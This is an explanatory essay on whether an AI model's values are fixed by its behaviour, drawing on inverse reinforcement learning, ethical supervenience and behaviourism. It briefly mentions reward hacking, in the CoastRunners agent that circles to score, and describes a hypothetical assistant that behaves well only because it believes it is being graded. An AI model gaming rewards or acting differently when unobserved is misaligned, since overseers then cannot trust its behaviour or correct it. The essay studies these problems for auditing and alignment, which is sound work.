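# Do an AI model's values supervene on its behaviour, and what can be inferred about goals from behavioural data?

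## What do "values", "behaviour" and "supervene" mean here?

An AI model's values supervene on its behaviour if no two models could behave exactly alike and still differ in what they value. This matters because people can observe what a system does but have to infer its goals, and several approaches to AI safety depend on that inference. In value learning, a machine infers what to pursue from evidence about people, mostly how they act, because engineers find it hard to write the goal down. In an audit, people study a model's outputs to judge what the model's own goals are.

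Philosophers have used the idea of supervenience since at least G. E. Moore's writing on value in 1922, and Donald Davidson brought the word into the philosophy of mind in 1970. Economists have estimated people's preferences from their choices since the 1970s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares that work with its newer counterpart in machine learning.

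### Supervenience

A set of properties A supervenes on a set B, called the base, when two things cannot differ in A without also differing in B. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a US dollar bill. The shapes on the bill supervene on the arrangement of the ink, because an exact copy of the ink has the same shapes. Being a genuine dollar does not supervene on the ink, because a perfect counterfeit has the same ink in the same places. It does supervene on a wider base that includes who printed the note and where. So a claim of supervenience, including one about a model's values, means little unless it states the base.

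The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) explains, it may mean that logic rules the difference out, or only that the laws of nature do. A metal's electrical conductivity varies with its thermal conductivity by a law of physics, and the link might fail in a world with other laws. For AI, the two readings could differ greatly. Perhaps present training methods never produce two models that behave alike but have different values, yet someone could build such a pair on purpose. Supervenience also runs in only one direction. Values could supervene on behaviour even if two models with the same values behaved differently, for example because they held different beliefs.

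A supervenience claim can be true without explaining why the dependence holds. Whether a note is a genuine dollar depends on who printed it because laws determine who may issue money, but the supervenience claim doesn't include those laws. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, wrote, "What is interesting is the reason why it holds." Sometimes the reason is trivial. For example, the truth of 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt simply because arithmetic never varies.

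The claim that values supervene on behaviour also doesn't tell us how to infer values from behaviour. A shopkeeper holding a banknote does not know who printed it. Even a visitor who knew the note's whole history could not tell whether it was money without knowing which printers have authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supervenience can hold by logical necessity without anyone being able to know by reasoning alone that it holds. A person can therefore accept that behaviour fixes values but deny that we can infer values from behaviour.

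### A mouse, some cheese and a bowl of water

Most formal work on inferring goals uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A small example illustrates nearly all of this vocabulary. A mouse lives in a corridor of three squares, with a door at the left end, a bowl of water in the middle square and a piece of cheese in the right-hand square.

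The square the mouse is on is the *state*, $s$. Its *actions*, $a$, are to step left, step right or stay. The *transition probability* $P(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. On a dry floor, stepping right from the water leads to the cheese with probability 1; on a slippery floor it might be 0.8. The *reward function* $R$ assigns a number to each state and so represents what the mouse is after. The *discount factor* $\beta$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\beta^t$ of its face value. A *policy* $\pi$ is the full rule for what the mouse does, or with what probability, on every square. "Step right until you reach the cheese, then stay" is a policy, and its value from a starting square $s$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

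$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R(s_0) + \beta R(s_1) + \beta^2 R(s_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

If cheese is worth 1 per time step and $\beta$ is 0.9, sitting on the cheese forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Two mice can want different things and still follow the same policy from every square in this corridor. The cheese mouse values only cheese, at 1, while the thirsty mouse values cheese at 1 and water at 0.5. At the water, the thirsty mouse would collect 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 by staying and 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 by walking on to the cheese, so it walks on, as the cheese mouse does.

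In a rebuilt maze, the door stands at a fork, with the water one step to the left and the cheese eight steps to the right. The thirsty mouse can get 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the water or 0.9⁸ × 10 ≈ 4.3 from the cheese, so it turns left. The cheese mouse turns right. Amin and Singh (2016) give a larger example in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent takes the shortest path to a square x, which leaves open whether another square, y, is also rewarding. The experimenter has to move the walls to find out that the agent values y, and prefers it when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

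### What counts as behaviour

"Behaviour" can mean at least three things here. A *behavioural record* is the finite set of inputs and outputs that someone has observed, such as a mouse walking from the door to the cheese on Tuesday. The mouse's full policy in the corridor also includes what it would do from squares where nobody has seen it start. The broadest sense covers the policies it would follow in all environments, meaning every maze that anyone could build. Amin and Singh formally distinguish observing an agent's trajectories from observing its whole policy, and they count two reward functions as *behaviourally equivalent* only if the same policies are optimal for both in every environment.

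The difference between the two mice does not supervene on any record from the corridor, or even on the complete corridor policy. If both mice plan perfectly, it does supervene on what they would do in all mazes. So an argument can refute the claim about records without refuting the claim about all environments. Defending the latter is not much use to someone who has only a record.

For a language model, the record consists of transcripts and test results. The policy in one kind of environment is the probability of each reply to each possible input in, for example, a customer-service deployment. The policies in all environments also cover every other deployment, with any tools and permissions, including situations that no tester has thought of. An auditor only has a record, but a model, unlike a mouse, is easy to reset and test again to extend that record.

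Some researchers define behaviour more broadly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which tries to bound what an AI system will do in new environments, includes both the system's decisions and the utility or reward values in the observed environment. A result that relies on this broader definition may not apply for someone who sees only the decisions.

### Whose values

"Values" also needs defining. The values a model *has* are its actual goals or preferences, if it has any. Which values it *ought* to have is a normative question, and there philosophers usually start from a supervenience base much wider than behaviour. A common thesis, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, is that no two actions can differ ethically without some natural difference between them.

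"Values" can also mean the values of the people a model learns from. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats values as psychological facts and describes standard value learning as a kind of transmission, in which a person reveals their values through behaviour and the AI forms a representation of them. A model could represent those values accurately and still pursue something different, as a salesman may know exactly what a customer wants but have other aims. People also sometimes want bad things, so their values aren't necessarily the ones a model should have.

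Value learning usually starts from human behaviour, while an audit starts from the model's behaviour. The table lists the facts each base would contain for each target.

| Base | Values the model has | Values the model ought to have | Values of the people it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural record | The model's transcripts and test results | Those transcripts, plus recorded human choices | Recorded choices, ratings and demonstrations |
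| Policy in one kind of environment | Its replies to every possible input in one deployment | Those replies, plus what people would choose in that setting | What people would do in every situation of one kind |
| Policies in all environments | Its replies in any deployment, with any tools and permissions | Those replies, plus what people would choose anywhere | What people would do in any situation at all |
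| Wider base | Also its weights, training history and surroundings | All natural facts | Also their brains, life histories and surroundings |

### From choices to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. They proposed using IRL to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems are optimising. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the data as a log of states, actions and next states, with the rewards missing. The log might record workers' choices between job offers or doctors' choices of treatment.

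Copying an expert's actions (imitation learning, or behaviour cloning) works while the situation stays the same. If someone moves the cheese to the left, a machine that has copied "walk right" from the corridor will keep walking right, whereas one that has learned "cheese is worth 1" can plan a new route. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes IRL as more generalisable than copying because it looks for the key features of an expert's trajectories. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a machine meant to outperform people needs a goal rather than a copy of their behaviour, and that people can inspect a reward function more easily than a policy.

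The other option is to write the reward by hand, which can go badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, so it never finished the course.

IRL works at scale on some problems. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a much broader target than route preferences: a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a system more capable than people could use it to make the world better for them than they could themselves.

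A reward function leads to a policy only through some process of choosing actions, which may be good or bad. Armstrong and Mindermann call this process the *planner* and treat it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function that together yield the observed policy are a *decomposition* of it. Both mice so far had perfect planners. Suppose a third mouse looks only one step ahead and values water at 0.1. At the fork it turns left, because it can see no other reward from there. A far-sighted mouse with the same reward function would walk to the cheese (worth 4.3, against 0.9 for the water). An observer who sees only that left turn cannot tell whether the mouse values water highly or is short-sighted.

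### Underdetermined, indeterminate, identifiable

A goal is *underdetermined* when the evidence doesn't settle what it is, whether or not there is a fact of the matter. It is *indeterminate* when there is no fact of the matter, so no further evidence could settle it. A mouse's behaviour in the corridor leaves its taste for water underdetermined, and its choice at the fork narrows down the possibilities.

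Human values may be in a worse position. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, the essay's author agrees with readers that a person's life goals might depend on which of two convincing moral arguments they heard. An observer who knew how the person would respond in both cases might know everything relevant and still be unable to say which goals are really theirs. The author suggests ranking all the courses of action open to an AI, taking the best one, and calling any utility function that recommends it the true one. A commenter objects that "best" is a normative word that nobody knows how to define. The objection seems right, and the proposal also replaces the question of what values people have with the question of what values an AI ought to serve.

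In the statistical sense, a goal is *identifiable* from a kind of data if, under stated assumptions, an unlimited amount of that data would determine it uniquely, possibly up to harmless changes such as rescaling. Amin and Singh point out, for example, that rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same choices everywhere. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) stresses that identifiability is a property of the process that generates the data, regardless of which algorithm learns from them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward function *partially identifiable* when several fit the data equally well even with unlimited data.

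Identifiability is closely related to supervenience. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models a source of data as a function $f$ from reward functions to data, so the data cannot separate $R_1$ from $R_2$ when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. In this model, the reward supervenes on the data exactly when $f$ is one-to-one. In the corridor, $f$ is not one-to-one, because it sends the reward functions of the cheese mouse and the thirsty mouse to the same policy. Even a one-to-one $f$ helps only an observer who knows $f$, and when the data are choices, $f$ includes the planner. A mathematician can stipulate the planner, but someone watching a person or a language model has to assume one or find it out some other way.

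## Does behaviour fix what a model ought to value?

A model's behaviour almost certainly does not fix what the model ought to value, because that also depends on what the people it affects need, what they have agreed to and what others have promised them. Most moral philosophers could accept this. It is less clear whether a machine that also observed all those facts could work out from them what it ought to value.

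### No ethical difference without a natural one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces ethical supervenience with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second embezzlement matched the first in the sum, the method, the customers' trust, what the manager did with the money and every consequence, it seems the second could not be right either. The general thesis is that no two actions or states of affairs can differ ethically without some difference in the natural facts, which here include facts about psychology and society as well as physics.

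Moore used the idea of supervenience to explain what it is for something to be valuable in itself. *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* notes that R. M. Hare usually gets the credit for introducing the term to ethics, in a book published in 1952. In Hare's example, a speaker who calls St Francis a good man cannot sensibly add that somebody else was exactly like him in every other respect but not good. Moore believed in real ethical properties and Hare argued against them, so the thesis has had supporters on both sides of that dispute from early on.

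There are two arguments for supervenience. The first generalises from examples. The reasoning about embezzlement also applies to genocide and to insulting a neighbour's hat, and one general thesis is simpler than a long list of separate impossibilities. The second comes from Henry Sidgwick, who wrote before Moore and Hare. People accept that some physical facts, such as the initial conditions of the universe, just happen to be so, but Sidgwick thought that in matters of right and wrong "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation."

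Philosophers have had trouble stating the base exactly. If gods are possible, two worlds could match in every natural respect but differ ethically because of how the gods treat each other. Widening the base to include all properties avoids this problem but makes the thesis trivial, because the base then includes ethical properties. These problems matter little for AI, where the proposed base, the model's behaviour, is only a small part of the natural facts.

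### The dissenters

Roberts (2018), in *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, denies that ethical concepts alone make the thesis true. People often justify one ethical judgement with another. They might say that an act was wrong because it was cruel, and cruel because it gratuitously harmed an innocent person, but "gratuitously" and "innocent" are evaluative too. Roberts argues that nothing in the concepts guarantees that this chain ends in a purely non-evaluative description. Someone who imagines a duplicate of St Francis may therefore have copied some of his evaluative features without noticing. One reply is that it is very hard to believe two worlds could match in every non-evaluative respect while Doris's action is brave in only one of them. That seems a good reason to accept the thesis, but it does not show that anyone who doubts it misunderstands the word "brave".

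Anandi Hattiangadi argues that two worlds could have the same natural facts but different ethical ones. Utilitarianism and Kantian ethics conflict, yet each seems conceivable in a world otherwise like ours, so each is probably possible if whatever is conceivable is usually possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that someone who has forgotten plutonium's atomic number can conceive of its being 100 or 110, without thinking that some plutonium atoms could have 100 protons and others 110.

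Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen keep the thesis but give its "cannot" a weaker sense. Fine holds that necessity has three separate sources: the identity of things, the natural order and the normative order (quoted in Schwarz, *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*). Rosen (2020), in *What is Normative Necessity?*, calls a claim normatively necessary if it would have been true whatever the non-normative facts had been. On his view, the basic principles of ethics are necessary in this sense, but there may be a remote possible world with the same natural facts as ours and different ethical principles. James Dreier objects that this makes morality a matter of luck. A parent's love for a child might have been evil in a world with the same natural facts, and it is hard to believe that the parent is merely lucky that it isn't evil in ours.

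None of this supports the claim that behaviour is enough. Supervenience is transitive, so if ethical facts supervened on a model's behaviour, they would also supervene on the natural facts as a whole, which include that behaviour. Anyone who denies that ethical facts supervene on the natural facts must therefore also deny that they supervene on behaviour. Rosen's distant worlds are also irrelevant to a comparison of two assistants deployed in this world, under the same moral principles. We can therefore safely grant that ethical facts supervene on the natural facts and ask what follows.

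### Two copies of one assistant

Split the natural facts into a model's behaviour, $b$, and everything else, $c$. If ethical facts supervene on natural facts, there is some function $g$ such that

$$e = g(b, c)$$

where $e$ stands for the ethical facts, including which values the model ought to have. Behaviour alone fixes $e$ only if changes in $c$ never make a difference to it.

Suppose a company installs two copies of an assistant, with the same weights and the same policy, in two care homes. Every evening each copy receives the same kind of log and sends a summary of each resident's day to the resident's eldest child. In the first home, the residents have agreed to this, and several forget their medicine, so the summaries keep them safe. In the second, the residents are healthy, and the company promised them when they moved in that it would tell their families nothing without asking. Nobody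 has told either copy about these arrangements.

The two copies behave alike, and would do so in any situation that either could face. But the second copy is breaking the company's promise without benefiting any resident, and it ought to give the residents' privacy more weight than the first copy needs to. This is consistent with ethical supervenience because the residents' health and agreements differ between the two cases, even though the software is the same.

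A defender of the behavioural claim could reply that both copies ought to have the same value, respect for what residents have agreed to, and that only its application differs. That may be right, and there may even be one set of values that every model ought to have in all circumstances. What a model ought to value would then supervene on behaviour, but only trivially, as the truths of arithmetic do, because it would never vary. Nobody could learn what those values are by watching the assistants, which send the summaries whatever they ought to value.

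Adding the residents' behaviour to the base narrows the gap but may not close it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity or hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation. Suppose nobody in either home asks for more heating. In one home the rooms are warm, and in the other the residents gave up asking years ago. The two homes have the same record of requests but different needs. A month of free heating might expose the difference, so a wider behavioural base would do better than the existing record. Someone would still have to decide that the residents' choices after that month count for more than their choices before it.

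### Some function, but which one?

A machine that knew all the natural facts could not work out the ethical ones from supervenience alone. Supervenience guarantees that some function maps the natural facts to the ethical facts, but it does not specify which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that supervenience is compatible with the view that everyone ought always to do what one particular person wants. That person's wants are natural facts, so two situations with the same natural facts would still have the same ethical facts.

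Supervenience leaves many possible rules open. Suppose that whether a summary is right can depend only on whether the resident agreed to it, whether it helps the resident and whether it helps the family. These three yes-or-no facts give 2³ = 8 kinds of case, which can be sorted into right and wrong in 2⁸ = 256 ways. All 256 satisfy supervenience, including the rule that every summary is right. By observing the home, the assistant can find out which of the eight cases it is in, but not which of the 256 rules is correct.

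If someone trustworthy tells the assistant that one kind of case is wrong, 128 rules remain, but the assistant has received an ethical premise. Supervenience then requires the assistant to judge the next case of that kind the same way. Sidgwick valued a principle of this sort as a guard against special pleading.

The correct rule might not be simple. It could in principle be an infinite list of complete descriptions of possible worlds, each with its own verdict. A machine that looked for a short rule would be assuming something that supervenience does not justify.

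People often confuse this problem with two others. The first is David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", which concerns arguments. On Daniel Singer's modern formulation, no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. The word "relevantly" excludes conclusions such as "either few people tell the truth or lying is ethical", which follows from "few people tell the truth" but gives no reason to think lying is ethical. The second is the naturalistic fallacy, which G. E. Moore named in 1903 and which concerns definitions. Moore thought it a mistake to define "good" as, say, "pleasant", because a person who understands both words can still sensibly ask whether some pleasant thing is good.

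Supervenience is about which facts can vary independently, not about arguments or definitions. Ball (1989) describes an apparent conflict in modern ethics between separating facts from values and holding that facts determine values. The two ideas are compatible if the first means that values can't be inferred from facts alone, and the second means that values can't differ unless the facts do. Both ideas hold for a banknote, whose history determines whether it is genuine, although a visitor could know that history and still be unable to tell. Armstrong and Mindermann also appeal to Hume, but they are concerned with inferring what people want, which is a psychological fact and not an "ought".

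### What each theory of ethics would mean for a machine

*Reductive naturalists* hold that ethical properties are natural properties. If goodness is pleasantness, a machine that learned to predict pleasure from people's choices would be learning about goodness, even if no one had told it that the two are the same. This helps value learning only if the machine's designers have picked the right natural property. Even then, people's choices will mislead the machine wherever they don't reflect that property, as when a smoker buys cigarettes and regrets it.

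*Non-naturalists* hold that ethical properties are a separate kind of property. Many of them would explain the badness of Alice's state by combining the natural fact that she is in pain with an ethical law that pain is bad. A machine could learn the natural fact by observing Alice. Nick Zangwill argues that people can know the laws only by reasoning, not by experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that this follows, since a chess move also wins because of general rules, and people learn those rules by experience. A machine could certainly learn from human speech which ethical laws people accept, but on the non-naturalist view this would not settle whether those laws are true.

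*Expressivists* think moral judgements express attitudes or plans and do not describe a special kind of fact. Hare explained supervenience by the need to teach standards, which an audience can learn only from a consistent pattern. Allan Gibbard explains it by the need for consistent plans. Critics object that practical needs would justify consistency only across situations similar to those people actually meet, whereas supervenience covers every possible world. That limited consistency would probably be enough for a machine. But if expressivists are right, a machine that has learned everybody's attitudes has learned some psychology and has not yet made a moral judgement. Its designers take a moral stand when they set it to act on those attitudes.

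The most encouraging view for value learners is that value depends on *idealised preferences*, meaning what people would want if they were informed and rational. Facts about human dispositions would then fix what is good for people. But nobody has ever been fully informed, so no record contains the relevant choices. A machine would have to correct the choices it observes, and Gabriel remarks that an approach that does this "is no longer strictly empiricist". The designers would also need to define "rational". If rationality means only choosing effective means to one's ends, an informed and rational person could still want to hurt somebody.

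### The charge against learning from behaviour alone

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker accuse some value-alignment research of deriving "ought" from "is". Their example is an argument that moves from the single premise "Few people tell the truth" to the conclusion that not telling the truth is ethical. They call this the naturalistic fallacy, which is Moore's term, but the mistake they describe is the one Hume identified. *Mimetic* alignment imitates what people do, so it would produce a machine as honest as the average person. *Anchored* alignment starts from a value such as honesty and would produce a machine that is always honest, apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to a would-be murderer.

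Their main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. This probably doesn't show a fallacy, because people at Microsoft could have built Tay without believing that it ought to copy whatever strangers wrote. It does show that someone has to choose whom a model learns from. Kim and colleagues make that point better with a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did. They suggest that it would have become a "demon wheelchair" if it had learned on a crowded New York street.

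Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a hybrid. Ethical principles determine which factual claims would have to be true for an action to be permissible, and observation checks those claims. One of their three principles is generalisation: an agent must be able to believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted on them. (The other two require agents to maximise utility and to respect autonomy.) For an agent $a$ with reasons $C$ for an action $A$, the test is

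$$\Diamond_a P\big(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\big)$$

Here $C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)$ means that $x$ takes the reasons to justify the action, $P$ means "it is physically possible that", and $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that".

Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches and the thief could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails. A machine might check this by asking shopkeepers how they would respond to widespread theft. Likewise, a plan to use an ambulance's siren on every trip would fail if surveys showed that drivers would then ignore sirens. Under the utility principle, the same driving policy can be right in one city and wrong in another because local expectations differ, much as with the care-home assistant.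 For example, pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where other drivers do not expect it but may be acceptable where they make room.

The proposal gives observation a clear role, but it depends heavily on how one describes the agent's reasons. A thief who steals only when the guard is off sick might pass, because shops may not lock up their goods against something so rare. Kim and colleagues try to block this by requiring the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the act, but the theft itself doesn't reveal those reasons. This may be why they want the part of an AI system that makes ethical decisions to consist of explicit rules. Language models are not built that way, though Kim and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes extract approximate rules from a trained system.

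### Adding a bridging premise

Proponents of value learning can reply that they also assume the machine should serve people's preferences, so they are not arguing from behaviour alone. From that premise and the observation that people prefer X, it follows that the machine should bring about X, other things being equal.

Kim and colleagues accept that a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" makes the argument valid, but ask what facts could justify it. In the earlier paper they also call the premise self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. This objection works against machines that imitate people's values, but much less well against machines that serve people, since an assistant can help a card cheat with the shopping without learning to cheat. The demand for justifying facts is also unfair, because by their own account facts alone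 could never justify an "ought", and their own principles would fail the same test. Anyone who states the bridging premise openly therefore does not commit the fallacy, but they still have to defend the premise, and behavioural data cannot justify it.

The wording of the premise also matters. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could align with and finds a problem with each.

| Target | What the AI does | Problem |
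|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | It may be too literal, as when King Midas got his wish |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | The user may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | People make choices that harm themselves or others, or have adapted to hardship |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | An informed person can still want harmful things |
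| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Stealing may be in the user's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | People disagree about which values and who should choose them |

Only revealed preferences can be inferred more or less directly from behaviour, and even then there is little data on emergencies and other rare situations where the stakes may be highest. Gabriel sees no clear reason to give these preferences authority over what an AI ought to do. Some of them concern other people's private lives, and an AI that automatically satisfied them could restrict those people's freedom.

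Gabriel prefers to align AI with values, but does not think that designers must first discover the true moral theory. In practice, a machine can be aligned only with somebody's beliefs about value, and people hold many different reasonable beliefs, so the task is to find principles that people could endorse as fair despite their disagreements. Behaviour would be useful evidence of what people believe and what they might endorse. The requirement of fairness is itself a bridging premise, and designers would have to use it to decide, for example, whether to include sociopaths' choices in the data.

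## Does behaviour fix what a model does value?

Behaviour more plausibly fixes the values a model has than the values it ought to have. Behaviourists in the philosophy of mind think behaviour completely fixes the values a model has, because they think wanting something is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Most philosophers now reject behaviourism. But the well-known objections refute different versions of it, and some do not refute the claim that matters most for AI, that two models with the same policy must have the same values.

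### Wanting as a disposition

Behaviourists identify each state of mind with a disposition to act in a particular way, as Stout explains in *Behaviourism*. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, a person can want coffee all morning without getting any. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a disposition as roughly a list of conditionals, possibly infinite, of the form "if input $i_1$ occurs, the system emits output $o_1$". For a language model, that list is its policy. On this view, a transcript is only evidence of what the model values, because it contains a few entries from the list.

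MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 6* (2011) illustrates the appeal of behaviourism with the Newcomers, green-tinged humanoids who move and speak just as people do but have nothing like a human brain. A politician suggests that they might have no beliefs, hopes or desires. A behaviourist would say this is impossible, because anything that behaves as the Newcomers do must have a mind.

The handout distinguishes two kinds of behaviourism. Analytical behaviourists think we can translate every statement about a mind into statements about behaviour. Supervenient behaviourists think only that two creatures cannot differ mentally without differing in how they are disposed to behave. The first view implies the second, but someone can accept the second and think the translation is hopeless.

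It also matters what counts as behaviour in the base. An arm going up is a bodily movement, while raising an arm is intentional. Likewise, a model's output is a string of words, and "the model lied" is already an interpretation of it. Counting the lie as behaviour puts an intention into the base, so it is unsurprising that an intention can then be inferred from it. The handout also includes the example of a person whose fingers might twitch if a surgeon put a probe into their brain. Behaviourists don't want to count this as a relevant disposition, because they hold that the inner workings don't matter. Similarly, the text a language model produces when an engineer alters its internal activations is not part of its policy.

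### Ice cream and axle grease

From about 1930, some philosophers hoped to define mental states in terms of behaviour, much as logicians had defined numbers in terms of sets. Putnam remarks in *Brains and Behaviour* that nobody ever managed to do this for the mind. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach gave the best-known reason for this failure. Suppose wanting an ice cream means being disposed to take one when someone offers it. A person who wants an ice cream still won't take it if they think it is axle grease, or if they don't want to owe anyone a favour. So the definition has to mention the person's beliefs and other desires, which are also mental states that need defining.

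This refutes translation, at least if the translator takes one desire at a time. It does not refute supervenience, because a person's beliefs and desires taken together might still depend only on their dispositions taken together. It does suggest how supervenience could fail, though. In Block's example, pain behaviour might come from pain and ordinary preferences, or from no pain and an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain. An assistant might similarly refuse to help with a fraud because it cares about the victims, or because it wants a high mark from whoever is grading it. Those two assistants would part ways as soon as they believed nobody was grading. To get a pair with the same policy, the second assistant must also believe, whatever happens, that somebody always is. (Whether a complete set of choices could ever separate such combinations of belief and desire is the subject of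 an argument by David Lewis and of the representation theorems of decision theory.)

### People who never wince

Doctors used to recognise polio by its symptoms. After they found the virus, they said some patients with every symptom had never had polio. Putnam thinks pain normally causes wincing and groaning, just as the virus normally causes the symptoms, and a cause is not made up of its effects.

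Putnam imagines "super-spartans", who have trained themselves for ideological reasons never to wince, scream or sweat when in pain. They admit to being in agony, but in pleasant, well-modulated voices. After millions of years, their children are born speaking the language and sharing the ideology, so even the infants don't cry. He then imagines "X-worlders", who refuse even to talk about pain and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may still be in pain, and may be thinking that another minute of it will make them scream and disgrace their family.

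If this story is coherent, statements about pain cannot be translated into statements about behaviour. The weaker claim that the meaning of "pain" guarantees some link with behaviour, which many philosophers still held when Putnam was writing, also fails. The statement that someone is in pain would imply nothing about what they will do, or even what they will probably do. Pain would also not supervene on actual behaviour, because an X-worlder in agony and someone who feels nothing could act alike until they died.

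It is much less clear that Putnam's examples refute supervenience on dispositions. In *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, Hocutt replies that behaviourists need only some discoverable difference between how a person is disposed to behave when in pain and when not, and don't need everyone in pain to moan. Putnam's story contains such differences. One super-spartan converts to our ideology and starts to wince, which a person who felt nothing presumably would not do. The X-worlder on the point of screaming seems disposed to scream.

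Putnam's defenders can stipulate that there is no such difference. Block reads the case as one in which laws of nature stop the X-worlders from ever showing pain, whatever happens. If that version is possible, it refutes supervenience on dispositions. It seems possible for pain, because one can imagine the feeling without the groan. The MIT handout suggests that a similar story about beliefs and desires would be less convincing, and leaves the reason as an exercise. The reason is probably that a desire is supposed to move its owner to act. If someone would not take power under any circumstances, however safe and easy, it would be hard to say in what sense they wanted it.

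Putnam also argues that what behaviour conceals need not stay hidden. Suppose scientists detected waves from human brains that they could decode into English, and the English matched what people were thinking. If the X-worlders' brains emitted the same kind of wave, and it decoded into complaints about pain, nobody would think this was a coincidence. Putnam then imagines a second kind of wave, found only in X-worlders, which decodes as gloating over how well the first kind has fooled everyone. The scientists would have to reconsider their conclusion. So evidence from inside a head can settle a question that behaviour leaves open, but further evidence of this kind can overturn the answer.

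### A machine that looks up its answers

Block argues against the idea that a disposition to converse sensibly, whatever the other person types, is enough for intelligence (meaning the possession of thought or reason, not cleverness). Putnam's style of argument is weak against this idea, because a person without pain can pretend to have it, but it is hard to see how something without intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Values are more like pain, since an intelligent agent that doesn't care about anyone can pretend convincingly to care.

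So Block needed a different counterexample. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one and prints the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can answer sensibly for an hour whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

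The obvious complaint is that nobody could build it. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, the number of strings is

$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourist was making a claim about what intelligence is. That seems fair against a definition. It would not be fair against someone who claimed only that no two systems anyone could actually build have the same policy and different minds.

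If the argument works, it refutes supervenience on dispositions as well as translation. Suppose the programmers use a complete theory of Aunt Bertha to choose the replies, so that the machine types exactly what she would. Bertha wants her nephew to visit more often, and the machine prints the same reproaches she would without wanting anything. Appealing instead to *capacities*, meaning what a system could do if willing and able, wouldn't help, because the machine has those too.

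Still, only one member of this pair has desires. Somebody worried about a secretly hostile assistant has in mind two agents with the same policy and conflicting desires, which this example does not provide. Block also accepts that Martians with inner workings quite different from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of process, looking up answers that somebody else thought of, does not count as intelligence.

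Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. Some possible behavioural differences appear in the objections Block discusses. The machine can't talk about this morning's news, and it has nothing to say after the hour is up. Block answers that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either, and that people also die before they can finish a 500-year conversation. These answers have some force. They show that an intelligent being could have the machine's limits, but a behaviourist may reply that a normal speaker doesn't have them, so the machine has not matched a normal speaker's dispositions.

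Another reply is that an intelligent system must avoid searching through an exponentially growing number of possibilities. Block points out that this is a condition on inner processes, and the dispute was about whether those matter.

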